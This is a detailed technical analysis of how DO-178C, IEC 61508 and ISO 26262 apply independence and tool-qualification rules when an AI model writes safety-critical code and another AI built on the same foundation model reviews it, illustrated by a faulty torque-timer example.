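The assessor could realistically find the timer error in two ways. One is to sample the torque function and notice that the third test's expected result contradicts the requirement. The other is to start from the tools. Under the 1997 draft, the functional safety assessment should also cover tools used for design or assessment, to a degree that depends on their effect on safety. An assessor who asks how the AI designer and the AI assessor are related has a reason to look more closely at the tests the AI assessor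 wrote. An assessor who only confirms that a review took place will miss the error.

### The torque function at ASIL D

The same function could be ASIL D in the motor of an electric power steering system. Someone at I3 must then review the hazard analysis, which establishes how dangerous too much steering torque is. Someone at I3 must also review the safety case and carry out the functional safety assessment. The review of the integration and test strategy needs only I2.

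That last review may offer the best chance to keep the error out of a car. If the strategy covers only clean torque signals, a reviewer from the braking team might point out that real sensors are noisy and ask for tests with scattered low readings. Tests with every eighth reading below the limit would expose the faulty timer at once, if their expected results came from the requirement and not the code.

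The I-levels don't apply to the review of the timer code or to the three tests, because these are verification. The project could let an AI assessor review the code, have the programmer's colleague sign the result, and still meet every independence level in Part 2. The I3 assessor would see the result later, probably as one line among many in the safety case.

DO-178C protects more directly against this error. At Level A, someone other than the programmer has to compare the code with its low-level requirements, and someone other than the tests' author has to check the test results. At SIL 3 and ASIL D, the most independent person has a much broader task and may never read the code. A separate department is better placed than a colleague to question a whole safety concept or resist pressure from the project manager. But noticing that a timer resets after one low reading depends mainly on whether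 anyone compares the code with the requirement, and a separate department isn't obviously better at that.

### The three standards side by side

The comparison below keeps the checks separate, because each standard requires independence for some of them and leaves it open for others.

| Standard and check | What the checker examines | Who may do it | Minimum distance from the author |
|---|---|---|---|
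| DO-178C, verification | Requirements, design, code and tests | A person other than the developer of the item, or a tool that achieves equivalence | A different person for 25 objectives at Level A and 13 at Level B; none at Levels C and D |
| DO-178C, quality assurance | Whether the project followed its plans and standards | Quality assurance staff | Separate responsibility and the authority to ensure corrective action, for 5 objectives at Levels A to C and 2 at Level D |
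| IEC 61508, verification | The results of each lifecycle phase | Whoever the verification plan names | No general minimum; sector standards may set one |
| IEC 61508, functional safety assessment | Whether the system achieves functional safety | One or more competent people whom the company appoints | During development: a person at SIL 1, a person or department at SIL 2, a department or organisation at SIL 3, an organisation at SIL 4 |
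| ISO 26262, verification | Requirements, design, code and tests | Whoever the project assigns | No I-level |
| ISO 26262, confirmation reviews | Key documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety case | A reviewer with the required I-level | I3 for the hazard analysis at every ASIL; for the safety case, I1 at ASIL B, I2 at C and I3 at D |
| ISO 26262, functional safety assessment | Documents, processes, and the suitability and effectiveness of safety measures | An assessor with the required I-level | None at ASIL A, I0 at B, I2 at C, I3 at D |

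## When may a tool's output replace an independent person's work?

DO-178C lets a tool replace an independent verifier only after tool qualification, which establishes that engineers can rely on the tool for a stated use without checking its output. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 have no equivalent clause, but each has its own scheme for deciding how far engineers can trust a tool. These schemes apply to development and verification work. Neither lets a tool serve as the independent assessor, because both standards define that role in terms of people, departments and organisations.

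### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a tool needs no qualification if the project doesn't use it to show that an objective has been met. A tool that could put an error into the software also needs none if someone verifies its output independently of the tool. Compilers usually avoid the need for qualification this way, because the team tests the compiled program.

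The condition is stricter for tools that cannot insert errors but could fail to detect them, because the independent check must include "confirmation of the activity the tool is eliminating, reducing, or automating". A code review tool lists only the problems it found, so confirming every one of them doesn't show whether the tool missed any. To verify the output, an engineer has to compare the code with the requirements again.

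In the torque project, the second engineer only read the AI assessor's clean report and signed it, which does not count as verifying the tool's output. The AI assessor would therefore need qualification at Levels A, B and C, where DO-178C requires a check of the code against its low-level requirements. Teams could easily make this mistake in good faith, because "an engineer reviews everything the AI produces" sounds like a complete check.

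### The criteria in DO-178C and the levels in DO-330

Section 12.2 of DO-178C sorts the tools that need qualification by the harm they could do. Criterion 1 covers a tool, such as a code generator, whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error within its intended use. Criterion 2 covers a verification tool that has the same risk and whose result the team also uses to justify dropping or reducing some other work.

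*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives a code checker as an example of Criterion 3. The tool checks that source code follows the project's coding standard, and the project claims credit only for that objective. If an analysis tool instead shows that no arithmetic overflow can occur, and the team cites this as a reason to skip its overflow tests, the tool falls under Criterion 2. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that a Criterion 2 claim removes one of them.

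The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (Criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, and justify dropping other work (Criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error (Criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

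DO-330 lists the objectives for each TQL. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, there are 76 at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, and most tools are TQL-5. At TQL-5, the project needs no evidence about how the developer built the tool.

An AI assessor that only reviews code therefore falls into the least demanding tool qualification level, TQL-5, even for a flight-control actuator at Level A. That is defensible as long as the other checks are sound. If the same tool also writes the tests, it automates two checks, but the wording of the criteria still allows TQL-5 for each use. The level rises only if the team uses one result to justify dropping some other activity.

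### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 divides offline tools, which do not run in the product, into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a static analyser or test-coverage tool, supports testing or verification, so an error in it can hide a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code.

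For T2 and T3 tools, Part 3 of IEC 61508 requires a specification or product documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour and any limits on its use. The project must also assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool's failures could affect the software, and then take measures against those failures. For T3 tools, it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification, from a record of successful use in similar work, validation tests, or both.

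In IEC 61508, a tool's class depends only on what kind of tool it is. A static analyser is T2 at both SIL 1 and SIL 4, whether or not an engineer repeats its work. Human checking instead affects the assessment of how much the project relies on the tool, which leaves more to the judgement of the project and its assessor than the table in DO-178C does.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), a guide for people who assess software under the standard, applies the SIL table for functional safety assessors to everyone who reviews software during the lifecycle. This is stricter than the 1997 draft of Part 1, which left the independence of verifiers to the plan or a sector standard. Under the guide, the reviewer of the torque code at SIL 3 should come from another department or organisation. An AI assessor belongs to neither,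 and a company that used one in place of the reviewer would have to record its reasons. The guide does not replace the standard, but a project whose assessor works from it should expect to be asked about the reviewer's independence.

### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, on supporting processes, covers "confidence in the use of software tools". The project first rates the tool's impact as TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and as TI2 otherwise.

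The project then rates tool error detection, its confidence that its own process will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 anything less. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is TCL1 and needs no qualification. A tool rated TI2 is TCL2 if it is also rated TD2, and TCL3 if rated TD3.

For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four qualification methods. The project can point to previous use of the tool, evaluate the process by which its developer made it, validate the tool by testing, or show that the developer followed a safety standard. At TCL3, ISO 26262 highly recommends the first two methods for ASIL A and B, and the last two for ASIL C and D. At TCL2, it highly recommends the last two only for ASIL D.

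Because later checks count towards the rating, a team can avoid qualifying a tool by strengthening the rest of its process. The rating is justified only to the extent that the team can show those checks would catch the tool's mistakes.

### One AI code reviewer under all three schemes

Suppose the AI assessor in the torque project only compares the code with the low-level requirements and reports any mismatch, and it cannot edit the code. Either a colleague of the programmer repeats the entire comparison, or nobody does.

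If the colleague repeats the AI assessor's comparison, DO-178C does not require the tool to be qualified, and the colleague provides the independence. Under IEC 61508 the tool is T2, and the project documents that it relies on the tool very little. Under ISO 26262 the tool is TI2 because it could miss an error, but the human review justifies TD1, which gives TCL1. The AI assessor may still catch something the colleague overlooks, but it saves no reviewing time.

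If nobody repeats the comparison, the AI assessor is a Criterion 3 tool under DO-178C and needs qualification at TQL-5. If the team also cites the clean review as a reason to write fewer tests, it becomes a Criterion 2 tool and needs TQL-4 at Levels A and B. The assessor remains a T2 tool under IEC 61508, but the project now has to explain in its assessment of reliance how it would find an error that the tool missed.

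The ISO 26262 rating depends on the testing that follows the review. If engineers write tests from the requirement and include noisy torque signals, the project could argue for TD2 and therefore TCL2. If the AI assessor also writes the tests, TD3 and TCL3 are much easier to defend, because the test with one low reading between two overloads repeated the designer's mistake.

| Standard | A person repeats the whole review | Nobody repeats the review | The tool also edits the code and nobody checks the edits |
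|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C at Level A | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the result justifies dropping other work | TQL-1 |
| IEC 61508 | T2 with low reliance | T2 with high reliance | T3 |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 | TCL2 or TCL3 | Probably TCL3 |

The last column matters because many coding assistants both find problems and offer to fix them. Accepting such a fix without checking it raises the number of tool qualification objectives on a Level A project from 14 to 76. DO-330 allows a project to qualify a tool's functions at different levels, but only with a protection mechanism that stops one function from affecting another. The simplest precaution is to give the AI assessor no permission to change files.

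### What evidence qualification requires

At TQL-5, the company that uses the tool does most of the qualification work. It starts with the tool operational requirements, a document that states what the tool must do for the project. The company then installs the tool in the environment where engineers will use it and tests it there against these requirements. It must also check that the requirements are complete enough to support the credit it wants to claim, and run the tool to confirm that its behaviour meets the project's needs.

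For a commercial tool, the user adds to the vendor's general requirements. According to an RTCA topic paper (2020), these additions include a description of the operational inputs, meaning a set of representative use cases for validating the tool. The use cases should cover the user's key issues, such as whether the tool handles particular constructs correctly.

The company must also identify and archive the tool's configuration, and analyse whether the tool's known problems affect the requirements. Pothon acknowledges that this analysis may be difficult without the vendor's data, but the DO-330 committee kept it at every level because a known limitation might reduce the credit the project can claim.

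All of this evidence belongs to one certification project, though a later project may reuse some of it. In aviation, authorities approve tool data as part of approving a specific system and do not approve the tool separately, according to a research report for the FAA from the DO-178B period. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a research agenda for AI in the engineering of physical systems, describes a regulatory body as qualifying the tools, which is not quite how aviation works.

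### Why language models are hard to qualify

The first difficulty is writing tool requirements that testing can verify. A coding-standard checker has a list of rules, and its user can write test cases for each one. The obvious requirement for an AI assessor is to report every place where the code fails to implement a low-level requirement. Nobody can list those places in advance, and a single miss during testing would mean the tool fails the requirement.

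A narrower requirement is easier to test. The company could require the tool to report any timer that resets after one low reading, but someone would have to think of that error first, and a conventional analyser could then look for it. A language model's advantage is that it may detect errors nobody listed, and that ability is the hardest part to specify.

A third option is to measure how often the tool misses errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company plants 300 errors in realistic code and the AI assessor finds all of them. If the planted errors are a fair sample, this shows with about 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of such errors. But this result is weak evidence about the conditional miss rate, the share of the AI designer's actual errors that the assessor fails to find, unless the planted errors resemble the ones the designer makes.

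DO-330 gives no acceptable miss rate for such a test. Pothon describes the aim as ensuring that tools are at least as dependable as the manual processes they replace, which would favour an AI assessor that found 97% of planted errors over engineers who found 80%. But the formal objective is compliance with the tool operational requirements, and a requirement to find 97% of errors fits poorly with a tool that replaces a check of all the code. An applicant who wants to justify the tool by comparing it with human reviewers would need the certification authority's agreement.

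Variable output is another problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, points out that a language model usually samples its words, so a fixed model can give different answers to identical inputs. If the AI assessor finds the timer error in nine runs out of ten, one successful test is weak evidence that it is reliable. The company would have to run each test case many times and decide in advance how to handle occasional misses.

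The same paper argues that a neural network has no low-level design that engineers can trace from requirements to source code. This matters a great deal for an AI designer whose code nobody checks, because TQL-1 requires evidence about the tool's development. It matters less for an AI assessor at TQL-5, where DO-330 requires no design evidence. It becomes a problem again at TQL-4, because the tool requirements must describe all the tool's functions and some of its architecture, and a foundation model has no complete list of functions.

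Tool updates are a more practical obstacle. DO-330 allows a project to reuse a tool's qualification as it stands only if the version, operational requirements and environment all stay the same. If the tool changes, the project has to analyse the impact and repeat the affected verification. IEC 61508 also requires qualification for each new version, though evidence from the previous version may count if the new one is unlikely to contain significant new faults. This is hard to show for a retrained model, because its developer cannot point to a few changed lines of code.

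A company that uses a model through a vendor's online service cannot archive the model and may not control when the vendor replaces it. Storing the model's weights on the company's own computers solves both problems. The company would also have to freeze the instructions, the settings, and the method of choosing which project documents the model receives, because changing any of these can change the review.

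### Does the rule on deterministic tools survive?

DO-178B allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which it defined as those that produce the same output for the same input in the same environment. Taken literally, the rule would exclude a language model that chooses its words by random sampling.

The FAA research report describes considerable confusion about the requirement that tools be deterministic. Engineers said they did not know how to demonstrate determinism, and the report concluded that the requirement did not appear realistically testable. One vendor argued that its tool was deterministic because users had developed more than 6,000 models with it.

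The FAA's Order 8110.49 had offered a looser reading, under which a tool could count as deterministic even if its output varied, as long as every possible variation was correct. The strict reading still applied to tools that affect the final executable image. Under the looser reading, an AI assessor could describe the timer error in different words each time and still count as deterministic, but it would have to report the error every time it checked the same code.

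The explicit rule on determinism seems to have gone from the current documents, although the published guides do not directly confirm this. The FAA comparison of DO-178B and DO-178C describes a complete rewrite of the tool section, with the qualification process moved to DO-330, but does not mention determinism there. Pothon's chapter on the principles of DO-330 does not mention it either. The FAA later issued Order 8110.49A, which deleted the chapter containing the looser reading of the rule, along with eleven others. Anyone relying on the rule's absence should check section 12.2 of DO-178C and the text of DO-330.

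The old rule can still apply to new projects because EASA lets applicants with established DO-178B processes keep using them, including for tool qualification, if they meet certain conditions. Applicants who do so must still meet the requirement for deterministic tools.

Even without an explicit rule, a tool has to pass its tests, and unstable output makes that harder to show. Stable output can still be wrong, though. A company can remove most of the variation by setting a language model to choose the most probable word every time, but if that model misreads the rule about single low readings, it will approve the faulty timer on every run.

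### What practitioners have tried

Seres (2025) calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a presentation for the German company Astra Labs. He recommends using language models as unqualified tools, provided the project can trace everything they generate and record whether someone has reviewed it. Astra Labs sells such a process-assurance product, so the advice suits its business, and Seres gives no detailed argument for the verdict on the slide. The difficulties with requirements and versions still support it, and a more capable model would not remove them.

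Seres also shows how an AI-written test can be worthless. The test checks a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature, but it gets the expected value by calling that same function. The two values always match, so the test can never fail, and a reviewer who looks only at the pass rate would miss this.

Nobody appears to have published a completed qualification of a language model under any of the three schemes. Developers have instead tried using conventional tools to check the model's output. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes FORGE, a system in which a language model writes code and three formal tools check it mathematically against an engineer's specification. On some runs, only one of the tools caught the defect, so the project needed all three. The paper presents the results as evidence towards a certification case and lists tool qualification and independence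 among what is still missing.

This approach replaces the problem of qualifying a language model with the more familiar one of qualifying tools with defined rules. DO-330's supporting material covers using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one, and recommends avoiding any common cause of error between them. The proofs also depend on the specification being correct.

Automotive work shows a similar division. *Generation and Verification* (2026) tested an AI assistant that can generate, edit and verify code, and scored its output against production code on 822 functions. The scoring used simple pattern-matching checks of coding rules, and the paper concludes that production use requires established automotive linters, conventional programs that check code against such rules. The assistant did not replace these tools even for coding rules, which are the easiest part of a review to specify.

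DO-330 also suggests that a company can qualify a tool at TQL-5 for a limited claim, then use its service history to support a larger one, for example by showing that later manual checks never find further errors. Pothon presents this as a reasonable path for ordinary tools. For a language model, the history would have to come from the version the company still uses, so frequent updates would force the company to keep starting a new record.

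The other route is to use dissimilar tools, such as two AI assessors that review the same code separately. DO-330 lists this as an alternative method but does not define its effect. In a separate paper on the subject, Pothon asks whether two unqualified tools can replace one qualified tool, and at which levels. He notes that certification authorities may give different answers. EASA's filter for AI-based tools and the ISO/IEC drafts on AI tools are separate from these schemes, so a project would have to raise the question with its own authority before dropping the human review.

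## Does an assessor built on the designer's foundation model satisfy the wording?

An assessor built on the designer's foundation model usually satisfies the wording if a person holds the independent role and uses the assessor as an aid. The independence rules in DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do not mention the checker's tools, so an engineer can use the same foundation model as the AI designer and still count as independent. The AI assessor can't hold the role itself, because all three standards give it to people, although DO-178C alone lets a tool replace the independent person. DO-178C's criteria for qualifying such a tool do not cover shared models, but an explanatory note in DO-330 comes close to doing so.

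Suppose a programmer in the torque example ran the AI designer and accepted its faulty code. Whether the project has met the wording depends on who or what it names as the checker.

### The AI assessor as the independent verifier

A project that simply lists the AI assessor as the reviewer does not comply with DO-178C, because the verifier must be another person or a qualified tool. The quality assurance rules have no clause allowing a tool. A company could let an AI assessor block a release automatically, but the assessor would still lack the authority to get a missing review done, and a project manager could switch it off.

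IEC 61508 describes its assessors as persons, departments and organisations, and ISO 26262 does the same for confirmation measures. The I-levels in ISO 26262 limit the pressure that one employee can put on another, so they do not sensibly apply to a tool. I2 requires that the reviewer not report to the same direct superior as the author. Read literally, this would favour an AI assessor because it has no superior, but assessors are unlikely to accept that argument.

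Researchers who build AI review systems have proposed other definitions of independence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes four kinds:

- Context independence: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- Temporal independence: it reviews the work in one pass, with no memory of earlier reviews.
- Structural independence: it is not subordinate to the model that produced the work.
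- Model independence: it is a different model, typically from a different developer.

A same-model assessor can have the first three if the company starts it in a fresh session and keeps it outside the designer's control. *Who Verifies the Builder?* adds the condition that the system that builds the software must not start, configure or stop the verifier. These precautions are sensible, but none is a category in the three standards, so a project can't claim independence by taking them. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system with separate agents, separate work queues and no shared conversation, but acknowledges that this "is not formal independence".

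*When Does a Second Model Help?* also considers giving the reviewer only the finished work, without the requirements, so that it judges the work on its merits. This precaution would break the DO-178C rules, because the code objective is compliance with the low-level requirements, which nobody can check without reading them.

### An engineer who uses the AI assessor as an aid

The project can instead name the second engineer as the verifier. Engineers on both sides of a review already use the same compilers and analysers, and the definitions of independence don't prevent this. According to LDRA's summary of DO-248C, independence requires either different personnel or different tools, so a different person is enough. DO-178C doesn't require the verification team to use different tools, but LDRA recommends it because developers get used to the limitations of their own tools and may overlook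 errors that another tool would catch.

DO-178C also allows reviewers to use aids. Section 6.3, quoted in AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews*, describes a review as an inspection that may be "guided by a checklist or similar aid". An AI assessor that lists points to check fits this description well. A checklist might include the question "Does the timer keep running after one low reading?", which the engineer has to answer by looking at the code. The AI review in the torque project also supplied the answer, so the engineer had only the review to inspect.

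None of the three standards specifies how many hours or lines of code make a review the engineer's own. The best guide is whether the engineer carried out the required activity, which for source code is the full comparison with the low-level requirements. The second engineer skipped this comparison. An engineer who makes it has performed the review, whether they read the AI report beforehand or use it afterward to look for anything missed.

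The wording does not distinguish these last two, but the order matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, points out that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer statistically independent of the builder. In the torque project, an engineer who has just read that the timer tolerates low readings is less likely to notice the reset.

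A simple test is whether the engineer's own notes would support the signature without the AI report. The engineer performed the review if those notes show where the code implements each part of the torque requirement. If there is only a signature, the AI assessor performed the review, and at Levels A and B the project needs either a qualified tool or another review.

Tools that rank problems are harder to classify. Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* describes a code analyser whose analysis engine contains no AI, which Qt says keeps it qualifiable under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. An attached AI model only explains, suggests and prioritises. This division is sound if the engineer works through every finding. If the engineer stops after the first twenty, the AI's ranking has determined which findings go unchecked, so the AI is doing part of the review.

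The same reasoning applies to functional safety assessment. An assessor from a separate department could use the designer's foundation model to search a long safety case and still have I3 independence. But ISO 26262 expects the reviewer of a safety case to judge whether it is correct and complete, and an AI summary that leaves out a weak argument can't support that judgement. Under IEC 61508, assessors often work from samples, and they should choose these themselves rather than leave it to the AI, because much of the judgement lies in that choice.

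### The AI assessor as a qualified tool

If no engineer repeats the comparison, the project has to rely on tool qualification. None of DO-178C's three criteria for tool qualification concerns what the tool shares with the one that wrote the code. An AI assessor that only reviews code is therefore at TQL-5 whether the code came from the same model, another model or a person. It is also a T2 tool under IEC 61508 in all three cases.

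ISO 26262 doesn't mention shared models either, but they affect its rating for tool error detection. The AI designer needs this rating too, and if the main check on its work is an assessor built on the same model, the project must justify its confidence that the assessor will catch the designer's errors. That would be hard for the torque code, where the designer and assessor both misread the same sentence.

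The part of DO-330 closest to this question is FAQ D.7, which covers using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, as when a qualified AI assessor checks an unqualified AI designer. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) works through a conventional version, in which an unqualified program generates code and a second generator and a comparison program check it. At Level A, the checking tools together need only TQL-5, while the first generator would need TQL-1 if its output went unchecked. This large reduction in qualification depends entirely on the checker catching the generator's errors.

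For this reason, FAQ D.7 calls for "common cause avoidance" and gives two examples. One is independent development, in which different people build the two tools in separate development processes, though they may work for the same organisation. The other is a dissimilar technical approach, such as checking an equation's solution by a different method.

An assessor built on the designer's model would probably not meet the example of independent development. The company may have written separate instructions and software around each tool, but in both tools the part that interprets the torque requirement came from the same training process. FAQ D.7 also warns that showing independent development may require more data than qualification normally does. Even at TQL-5, a company may therefore have to ask the vendor how it built the model.

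Giving the same model a different instruction would hardly count as a dissimilar technical approach. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes a better candidate, in which a small language model proposes a sensor configuration from a written requirement and a rule-based check releases the proposal only if it can derive the sensor's coordinate and polarity from the text. It also warns that using a second model is not enough to establish independence. A project could apply the same idea to the torque code by calculating the expected results with a small program that an engineer wrote from the requirement.

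Pothon goes further than FAQ D.7. He argues that two tools are not dissimilar if they use the same libraries, and that even two tools written in the same programming language might not be dissimilar, because they share a compiler or interpreter. A shared foundation model is a much larger common component than a library. But his standard may be too strict for ordinary tools, and he presents it as his own opinion.

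There is little official guidance on this question. The Forum for Aeronautical Software could not reach a consensus on dissimilar tools in 2015 and withdrew its proposal for a paper. It later published a summary of its discussion as *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017). None of the 20 titles publicly listed on EUROCAE's *Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS)* page mentions AI or shared models. Pothon advises applicants to put their evidence of dissimilarity in the certification plan and submit it to the authority as early as possible.

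Adding a second AI assessor built on another vendor's model would not remove the need for qualification. Pothon argues that an unqualified tool earns no credit for a check, so any number of unqualified tools also earn none. He mentions that projects have sometimes gained acceptance for two unqualified file-comparison programs in place of one qualified program. Comparing files, however, is much simpler than interpreting a requirement.

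Qualifying an AI assessor does not settle who handles its findings. If the programmer runs the assessor and dismisses its correct report of the timer reset as a false alarm, the final judgement on the code comes from the person who wrote it. The DO-178C definition does not cover this case. Since its aim is objective evaluation, someone other than the programmer should decide which findings to dismiss. The programmer also should not be able to run the assessor repeatedly and keep only the clean result.

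### Who is the developer when a model writes the code?

Independence in DO-178C depends on who developed the item. The developer of the torque code could be either the programmer who ran the AI designer or the model that wrote the code.

Existing documents on code generators mostly treat the programmer using the tool as the developer. A draft from the DO-178B period, on which EASA consulted, referred to a "software developer" who wants credit for using auto-coding tools, which makes the tool's user the developer. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, objected that a generator needs no qualification if the applicant verifies its output in the same way as a human programmer's. This treats the generator like a programmer but leaves responsibility with the applicant. LDRA's *Testing auto generated code for safety critical systems* says that, under ISO 26262, a development team must show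 that its source code complies with the design even if it uses model-based development, in which tools often generate the code.

The argument for treating the model as the developer is that DO-178C allows a tool to do the independent verifier's work, so it seems arbitrary to ignore the tool when it does the developer's. The programmer may never have thought about what happens after one low reading, and the model's output reset the timer. If the model is the developer, an assessor built on the same model is checking its own work and can't be independent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* adopts a similar principle for AI agents, under which nothing the building system produces, including its tests, counts as evidence by itself.

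This argument has a gap, because DO-178C's tool clause covers only verification. The standard deals with tools that write code through Criterion 1 for tool qualification, and no clause makes them developers.

It is also unclear when two AI tools would count as the same developer. They could be two sessions of one product, two products built on one model, or two models that a vendor adapted from a common base. Ghanem treats such sharing as a matter of degree and includes models trained to copy the outputs of the same "teacher" model. The DO-178C rule requires a yes-or-no answer, which is easy to give when the developers are people.

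The consistency argument could also weaken the human check. If the model is the only developer, the programmer is "a person other than the developer" and could meet the independence requirement for a Level A code review by reviewing the code alone. That would be a poor check if the programmer had caused the error, for example by telling the AI designer to reset the timer whenever torque returns to normal.

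The text therefore supports treating the programmer as the developer. A cautious project would go further than DO-178C requires and give credit for an independent check to neither the person who instructed the AI designer nor an unqualified tool built on the same model.

By the same reasoning, if the second engineer asked the model to write the tests, the second engineer is their author. At Level A, someone else must then check the test procedures and results. If the programmer had asked the model for both the code and the low-level tests, the project would break the rule that these need different authors, even if the model produced them in separate sessions.

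### Two companies that rent one vendor's model

Suppose the maker of the industrial machine must use an independent organisation to assess the torque function at SIL 3. It hires an assessment company with its own owners, staff and budget. The machine maker writes its code with a vendor's foundation model, and the assessment company uses the same vendor's model to read the evidence.

The assessment company still appears to be an independent organisation. IEC 61508 requires it to be separate in management and other resources, and ISO 26262 has a similar condition at I3. In this context, "resources" most naturally means things like staff and money, which a manager could withhold to influence the assessor. Someone could argue that the model is also a shared resource, but neither company can cut off the other's access to it. If a common supplier were enough to end independence, two companies that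 bought the same compiler would not be independent either.

The argument is stronger if the assessment company uses the machine maker's own installation of the model, because the machine maker would then control the model's instructions, the documents it can search, and whether the assessor has access. The installation is a resource in the ordinary sense, and the assessor should not depend on it.

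Ghanem makes the same point about IEEE 1012. Two organisations can comply with the standard, with technical, managerial and financial independence, and still share blind spots because they license the same model. He argues that using different vendors only partly solves this, because vendors often train their models on much of the same public data. A clause requiring different vendors would be easy to audit but would leave a possible common cause of error.

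Under the wording, two companies that enter the same requirement into the same model can count as more independent than two colleagues on one team, one of whom reviews the code by hand. But the colleague's review is probably more useful for catching the timer error.

The definitions of independence do not require the assessment company to disclose its model. However, an assessor who examines tools, as the 1997 draft of IEC 61508 expects, should include the designer's AI tools and their own, and consider what they share. Under DO-178C, hiring a second company does not affect a review's independence.

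### Verdicts for each standard

The table separates the rules in the standards from published interpretations, which include the explanatory FAQ in DO-330. The verdicts in the last column are inferences that an authority or assessor could dispute. "Yes" means an arrangement with an assessor built on the designer's model can meet the independence wording.

| Standard and arrangement | Standard's text | Published interpretation | Verdict (inference) |
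|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, AI assessor named as verifier | The verifier is a person other than the developer | LDRA advises keeping evidence that such a person did the work | No |
| DO-178C, engineer verifies with AI as an aid | A person performs the activity; a review may use a checklist or similar aid | LDRA recommends different tools for the verification team | Yes, if the engineer makes the full comparison |
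| DO-178C, qualified AI assessor replaces the engineer | A tool may achieve equivalence; the criteria do not cover shared models | FAQ D.7 calls for common cause avoidance; Pothon rules out shared libraries | Yes on the criteria, but probably not under FAQ D.7 |
| DO-178C, quality assurance | Independence includes authority to ensure corrective action; there is no tool clause | None specific to AI | No for the AI assessor alone; yes as an aid |
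| IEC 61508, verification | The plan or a sector standard sets the independence | The 61508 Association's guide applies the SIL table to reviewers | Yes, unless the plan, sector standard or assessor demands a separate person |
| IEC 61508, functional safety assessment | The assessor is an independent person, department or organisation | None on shared models | No for the AI assessor alone; yes as an aid, even with one vendor for both companies |
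| ISO 26262, verification | No I-level applies | The 2018 comparison with DO-254 found independence only for confirmation measures | Yes, but the tool still needs a confidence rating |
| ISO 26262, confirmation measures | I1 to I3 require a different person, team or department | 42how describes the levels in terms of personnel | No for the AI assessor alone; yes as an aid, even with one vendor for both departments |

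## What errors is independence meant to catch, and do the standards address shared causes?

An independent check can fail in two ways. The checker may see an error and let it pass because of a deadline, pressure from a manager or loyalty to a colleague. Or the checker may miss the error by making the same mistake as the author. The rules on departments, superiors and budgets address the first problem. DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also address shared causes of error, but mostly in sensors, processors and programs, and hardly at all in the people and tools that check the work.

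### Pressure and blind spots

Suppose a colleague reviewing the torque code notices that the timer resets after one low reading, but says nothing because the release is due the next day and they report to the same manager as the programmer. A reviewer who reports to a different manager, as ISO 26262 requires from I2 upwards, has less to lose by reporting the fault.

If the colleague is under no pressure but misreads the requirement in the same way as the programmer, moving them to another company would not help. The project needs someone who reads the requirement differently, and that person could sit at the next desk. The concern in DO-248C about a single misinterpretation relates to this second purpose.

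A same-model assessor does fairly well on the first purpose. It has no salary, manager or friendship with the programmer that might keep it from reporting the timer. Some pressure remains, though, because the people who choose its instructions and decide which findings to dismiss still have deadlines.

The assessor's value for the second purpose is uncertain. Authors miss their own errors partly because they remember what they meant to write. A fresh session of the model has no such memory, so it can catch slips the designer made while writing, such as a wrong variable name. But if the model tends to misread "a single reading below the limit", a fresh session will tend to misread it too. Organisational independence, the separation of people and departments, gives little assurance against such shared errors. The relevant property is failure independence, the absence of a shared cause that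 makes designer and assessor fail on the same case.

### Shared causes in components

ISO 26262's vocabulary defines independence as either the absence of dependent failures between elements of the vehicle's systems that could violate a safety requirement, or the organisational separation of the parties who carry out an action. The second meaning normally applies when a company asks whether its AI assessor is independent, and it doesn't mention failures.

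ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) includes a method for finding shared causes of failure. Part 9 has a clause on the analysis of dependent failures and an annex with a framework for identifying them. This analysis is important in decomposition, for example, where a project splits an ASIL D requirement between two elements and develops each to a lower ASIL. The project may do this only if the two elements are sufficiently independent, so its engineers have to look for anything that could make both fail together, such as a shared power supply, a shared library or a mistake in a common specification. If they applied the same analysis to an AI designer and an AI assessor built on the same foundation model, that model would be the first shared cause to list.

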